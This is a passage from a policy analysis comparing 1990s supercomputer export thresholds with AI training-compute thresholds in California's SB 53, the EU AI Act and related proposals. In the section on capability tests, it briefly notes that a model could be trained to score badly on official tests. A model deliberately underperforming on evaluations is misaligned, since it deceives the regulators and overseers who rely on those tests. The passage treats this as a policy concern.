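Sacks's and McCandlish's descriptions of leading models can both be accurate. If the largest model of 2026 took about 10²⁷ operations to train and most other strong models took less than 10²⁶, Sacks is describing the top of the range and McCandlish the rest. The smaller models matter more for choosing a threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can do what the best models did a few months earlier, how far it falls below 10²⁷ is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

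Sacks's point about cost is stronger against some versions of the rule than others. Anthropic's proposal applies to large developers. If "large" keeps its California meaning of $500 million in revenue, a startup that spends $14 million on a training run would avoid the strictest duties. It would face them if Congress set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations with no minimum revenue. Companies that sell powerful models in Europe already face a 10²⁵ threshold there, although the EU lets them show that a model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

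A lower threshold would also cover many models sooner. By mid-2025 developers had trained more than 30 models above 10²⁵, about as many as Epoch AI expects above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the tenfold reduction that Anthropic wants would offset only about two years of progress.

### A duty costs less than a denial

An error in the 1990s limits could block a harmless sale or let a dangerous one through. An error in a training-compute threshold has different consequences, because the threshold mostly requires a developer to do paperwork and tests, and the developer can usually still sell the model.

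Covering too many models is therefore a fairly minor mistake. In the nearest parallel from the 1990s, exporters had to give notice before shipping faster computers to Tier 3 countries, a rule that covered thousands of mostly routine sales. Even with the 200 models that Epoch AI projects by 2030, officials would have far fewer cases to read.

Missing a dangerous model could do much more harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. Under the law, companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government can verify their claims. If a leading model is below the threshold, officials lose evidence about the systems they most need to understand. The government's reviews of encryption products had a similar purpose.

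The Center for Data Innovation treats setting a threshold too low and setting it too high as roughly comparable errors. That seems wrong for rules that only require reports, where a threshold that is somewhat too low does less harm. There is also less reason to fear a repeat of export-grade encryption, which companies deliberately weakened to stay within the key-length limit. A developer that stays below 10²⁶ operations to avoid a report has usually found a more efficient way to train its model, which it would want to do anyway.

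California's November recommendations would change this balance because they include the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. If a training-compute threshold determined which companies faced such a cap, it would work much more like an export limit, and an error could stop valuable research or let a dangerous project continue.

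### Can governments control the weights?

A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has since repealed, would have required a license to export the weights of "controlled models". *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the government again used 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for these models. Companies from the United States and close allies would have had exceptions for many destinations.

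The rule did not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or to closed models less capable than the best open-weight one. Officials thus built foreign availability into the definition of what was controlled. When someone published a better open-weight model, the control on weaker closed models would lapse without a new rule, whereas the MTOPS thresholds stayed in place until the President changed them.

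Model weights that are already public are much like encryption software, because one copy abroad is enough for a model to spread, as it was for PGP. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because so many open models are freely available and many come from other countries. A US license requirement would not bind foreign developers. It would also invite free-speech challenges like those programmers brought against the encryption rules, although people cannot read weights as they read source code.

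The comparison with encryption is weaker for the strongest closed models. Companies that made encryption software wanted to sell copies abroad, so export limits reduced their sales. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that run in data centers, and they keep the weights secret to protect their business. They already do most of what a license rule requires, and the rule does little to prevent theft of the weights.

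Hardware also limits how useful a copy is. PGP ran on any home computer, but DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up nearly 700 gigabytes, and running it at a useful speed takes a server with about eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. The chip controls therefore still affect how many people in China can use a model they can download for free. Smaller models don't need such a server. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop.

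The most important difference between encryption and AI is how hard it is to make a better version. A programmer could write strong encryption from a textbook, and once 128-bit keys were free, longer ones added almost no security. A better AI model still takes a large budget to build and is still worth having, so the best closed models stay ahead of the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI measured this gap for hacking skills in October 2026 and found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

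A perfectly enforced control on closed weights could therefore keep a given hacking ability out of foreign hands for about half a year, unless open-weight developers slowed down too. That delay might be long enough to fix the software flaws a new model can find. It is much shorter than the seven and a half years the encryption limits lasted, and cheaper training could shorten it further.

backslashN drew a more general conclusion from McCandlish's disclosure, that it was "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous abilities need. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 29,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That many chips would be hard to hide, but smugglers may have brought nearly five times as many into China in 2024. If methods became three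 times as efficient, fewer than 10,000 would be enough to train an equally capable model.

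## How can a numerical threshold be kept current, and what could replace it?

In December 2000, GAO judged the computer controls ineffective and collected 12 ideas for repairing or replacing them. It did not assess whether any would work, but it reported the objections from officials, laboratories and manufacturers.

| Idea | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Count a computer's processors | No more accurate than MTOPS, and experts did not agree on what counts as one processor |
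| Compare the power a computer uses with its speed and size | Equally fast machines in different boxes would get different results |
| Measure speed with Linpack, a standard benchmark | The result depends on the operating system, and designers could find ways around the test |
| Tie the threshold to sales of mass-produced processors | Sales data might be unreliable and have nothing to do with national security |
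| Control computers fast enough for the Top500 list | None reported |
| Tag exported computers and monitor them remotely | Buyers would have to cooperate and could tamper with the tags, which would not reveal what a computer was doing |
| Rate a computer at the largest size its owner could upgrade it to | Owners could still build clusters or fit newer chips |
| Raise the threshold to the speed of clusters | Officials would have no consistent way to choose the level |
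| Control military software | Owners already protected sensitive programs, and nobody could control commercial ones |
| Control the equipment that links computers | It was cheap, and manufacturers around the world made it |
| Control the speed between processor and memory | The Defense Department was still studying the idea |
| Develop military countermeasures | A study required by Congress would leave out computers sold without a license |

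Most of these ideas did not address clusters, but some would have stayed current longer than an MTOPS limit. A limit of eight processors, for example, would not have needed raising each time chips got faster, though there would still have been pressure to raise it as manufacturers put more processors in each server.

When officials later wrote rules for AI chips, they returned to two of the ideas. The 2022 rule limited the speed of the links between chips, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 includes a limit on memory speed.

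### Scheduled review

A government can commit to reviewing a threshold on fixed dates. Experts convened by the Defense Department in December 1997 recommended reviewing the speed measure every two years, and Goodman and colleagues wanted officials to recalculate their two bounds every year. With a yearly review, officials could have raised the 7,000 MTOPS threshold in 1997, when the forecast lower bound passed it, instead of in mid-1999. But a review's value depends on the quality of its analysis. The 1998 act required a report to Congress before each increase in the notice level, and GAO found those reports inadequate.

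California's SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a report for every year through 2039. The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether outsiders can check that it is covered, and how simple the test is. It also has to follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes.

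The main weakness is that the department can only recommend changes. If legislators acted on the first report during 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028. By then, if training methods keep improving threefold a year, developers could reach a given ability with about a third of the computing they needed when the department wrote its report. But the delay gives companies time to prepare, and elected legislators keep the final decision.

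The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, so commenters could not discuss the July attack on Hugging Face or Anthropic's December disclosure. The department can still consider both on its own.

### Delegated power

Legislators can avoid this delay by letting an agency or an executive change the number. Under the 1990s computer rules, the President could raise the license threshold without a new law, though Congress later made him wait before raising the notice level. This was quick, but it gave manufacturers one office to lobby. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS, for example, followed a request from their coalition and relied on an industry forecast that proved largely wrong.

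The European Union has delegated the same kind of power to the European Commission. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a duty, not just a power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object to an amendment.

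The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the French government wanted an update by August 2, 2025, when the rules began to apply. That July, the Commission was planning to brief member states on a change, according to Bertuzzi (2025). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The official text of July 27, 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

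AI thresholds are hard to keep current partly because people disagree about whether to raise or lower them. With MTOPS, people argued only over how far and how fast to raise the threshold. France and Germany want a higher European threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, while Anthropic wants American legislators to lower theirs to 10²⁵. The two reasons in Article 51 for changing the threshold also support opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, which favors a lower threshold. More efficient hardware lets more companies reach any given total, which favors a higher one if the aim is to cover only the leaders.

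Changing a threshold also leaves companies less certain of their duties. Under the AI Act, a developer is expected to know early that it will cross the threshold, because it has to allocate computing power before training starts. If the Commission lowered the threshold during a training run, the developer could face duties it had not planned for.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends reviewing thresholds regularly. It also discusses having developers notify officials when they commit resources to the first stage of training. Developers would avoid most surprises if each change applied only to training runs that started after it.

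California legislators twice considered delegating updates to officials. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, subject to a board's approval, according to the California Legislature. In July 2025, SB 53 still let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California State Assembly. Legislators removed that power by September to satisfy opponents, so lobbying can prevent delegation as well as influence how officials use delegated power.

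### Automatic adjustment

A formula could raise the threshold by a fixed percentage each year, or tie it to a rank among the world's fastest computers. Such a formula leaves less room for lobbying once it is in force.

Suppose that in June 1993 the government had adopted a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, the number it announced that autumn. A fixed threshold would have stayed at 2,000 MTOPS. An indexed threshold might have doubled every 18 months, or risen 59 percent a year, to match a common estimate of growth in computing power per dollar. A rank-based threshold would have required a license for any computer at least as fast as the 500th on the Top500 list.

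The list uses Linpack results, and in the table one million Linpack operations per second equals one MTOPS. This conversion is rough, since the experts who met in 1997 found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two.

| June | Fixed | Indexed | 500th-fastest computer | Actual threshold (from 1996, civilian buyers in Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 420 | 195 |
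| 1996 | 2,000 | 8,000 | About 3,000 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| 2000 | 2,000 | 50,800 | 44,000 | 20,000 |
| 2001 | 2,000 | 80,600 | 68,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 2,000 | 128,000 | 134,000 | 190,000 |

By October 1999 a single Power Mac G4 exceeded the fixed threshold. The indexed threshold would have spared exporters that problem, but it would have stood at 8,000 MTOPS in 1996, well above the 4,800 that the Stanford study projected foreign buyers would reach anyway. It would also have passed the 7,000 at which the study's next group of military applications began. Officials would have stopped controlling some computers that they could still have kept from weapons laboratories.

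The indexed result also depends heavily on the growth rate, which officials would have had to choose in 1993. The threshold would have reached about a million MTOPS by 2002 if it had doubled every year, but only 29,000 if it had doubled every 28 months, the rate implied by the Stanford forecast. An index also preserves any error in the starting number. A threshold that started at the old level of 195 MTOPS and doubled every 18 months would have reached 12,480 by 2002, about the speed of a fast new desktop two years later.

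The rank-based threshold needs no forecast because it follows the computers that people install. It would have doubled about every 13 months. Supporters told GAO that the list uses a public benchmark that anyone can test, and that one or two new chips would not suddenly change the threshold.

But a threshold set by rank always covers the same number of computers, whether or not they are dangerous or can be controlled. In 1996 it would have required licenses for servers that foreign buyers could easily get. Manufacturers also could not be sure where the threshold would be when a computer they were designing went on sale, because the list changes twice a year.

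Sandia National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, suggested an index based on sales. Every six months, the Commerce Department would identify the American processors that had recently entered mass production and set the threshold at a multiple of their speed. A manufacturer might first have to sell 100 or 500 units of a new computer in the United States. Such a rule would probably have delayed the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, since the servers that officials cited had barely gone on sale.

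Whether a formula should raise or lower a training-compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. The largest training runs grew at least fourfold a year up to 2024. If a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 had grown fourfold a year, it would have reached 6.4 × 10²⁷ by October 2026 and covered very few models. If it had fallen by two-thirds each year to keep pace with better methods, it would have been about 3.7 × 10²⁴, or roughly 1/1,700 of the higher figure.

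A threshold could also be a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning projected that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But if the largest run of 2026 took about 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, the same as now, and would miss the same capable models. Developers would also need to know how much computation their rivals used in training, which most keep secret.

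The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have adjusted its dollar limits each year, but only for consumer price inflation. At 3 percent inflation, a $100 million limit would have risen to $103 million in a year, a trivial change compared with a threefold improvement in training methods.

### Controls on users and uses

Officials could instead control who gets a product and what they do with it. Such controls don't go out of date as computers get faster, because selling to a weapons laboratory is a concern however fast the computer is. The United States already used them alongside its thresholds in the 1990s, and they failed when sellers misjudged their customers or buyers used intermediaries. They also required officials to know a lot about foreign laboratories. For their 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked American agencies which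 countries could use fast computers for which military work, and received few answers.

Cloud computing makes this somewhat easier. An exporter in the 1990s lost track of a computer after delivery, whereas a data center operator keeps the machines and knows at least who pays for them. The November 2026 rule on data centers relies on that knowledge, because it depends on where customers have their headquarters. But a customer can still hide behind a shell company, and the operator may not know what the customer is running.

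Rules about use also cover some AI harms better than others. The Center for Data Innovation points to state laws that apply to how people use a system. These laws suit problems like discrimination and surveillance, but they would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer was involved.

### Tests of capability

A law could also cover models based on direct tests of what they can do. The EU already does this in principle. Article 51 covers models with "high impact capabilities", and the 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

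The 1990s equivalent would have been the benchmarks that Gordon Bell proposed. These benchmarks would have distinguished a Cray from a cluster with a similar rating, but they could be run only on a working machine. Manufacturers told GAO that they would never agree on which benchmarks to use, and that designers could get around any that officials chose.

AI developers could likewise train a model to score badly on the official test. Even without such training, a test can miss abilities that users find later, for example by giving the model better tools.

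The timing of tests is another problem. A developer knows in advance how much computing it plans to use, but it can test the finished model only after training, when somebody may already have stolen the model or it may already have caused harm inside the company. The developer also can't be sure before training which duties will apply.

Two proposals would partly solve this. California's November 2026 recommendations call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. The state has also passed laws to establish a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models. The European Commission has discussed asking developers to forecast when a model will exceed the highest risk level any of their models has reached (Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting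 systemic risks*). Forecasts would give officials some warning, though the industry forecasts behind the MTOPS increases were not always reliable.

A training-compute threshold can still be a useful first filter because it is easy to apply and developers can plan for it. Officials would then use capability tests to decide which models above the threshold need strict rules, and could add dangerous models from below it. The EU's law allows both steps, but the Commission postponed work on the detailed criteria for systemic risk in its 2026 priorities.

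### Rules for companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of regulating each large model. Spending on AI research and development could determine which companies are covered. They argued that training compute was becoming a poor guide to a model's abilities, and that many risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its models and uses them internally. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to a guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, on which he advised.

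This approach has practical advantages. A company knows roughly what it will spend before it starts training, and a more efficient training method doesn't free it from the rules. Anthropic would have the same duties for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations as for one trained with 10²⁷.

A test of the seller's size would have been nearly useless for 1990s exports. Silicon Graphics was a large, well-known manufacturer, and the danger came from the laboratory that bought its servers. A company test makes more sense for AI developers, which control how they build a model and how they first use it.

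Some proposed state AI rules set thresholds based on a developer's spending or size. A Michigan bill would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all its models in the past year. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had DeepSeek's R1 in mind, because its reported training cost was low but the experiments leading up to it cost much more. A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several signs of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI employees.

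Critics of company tests worry most about small developers, which SB 53 also mentions as a possible future risk. A provision dropped from the bill would have required the Attorney General to report to the Legislature if such developers became dangerous, but legislators would still have had to pass a new law to cover them.

SB 53's financial test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers escapes the law's strictest duties. A spending test would cover that company, but officials would have to decide which costs count as AI research at a firm like Google, which also uses AI in search and advertising. Companies can also lobby over financial thresholds as easily as over MTOPS, and SB 53's opponents have already won a higher revenue limit.

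California now applies its strictest duties only to developers that meet both a company test and a model test, so a rich company that trains efficiently or a small company with a very large model can avoid them. A law could reduce these gaps by applying to any developer that meets either test.
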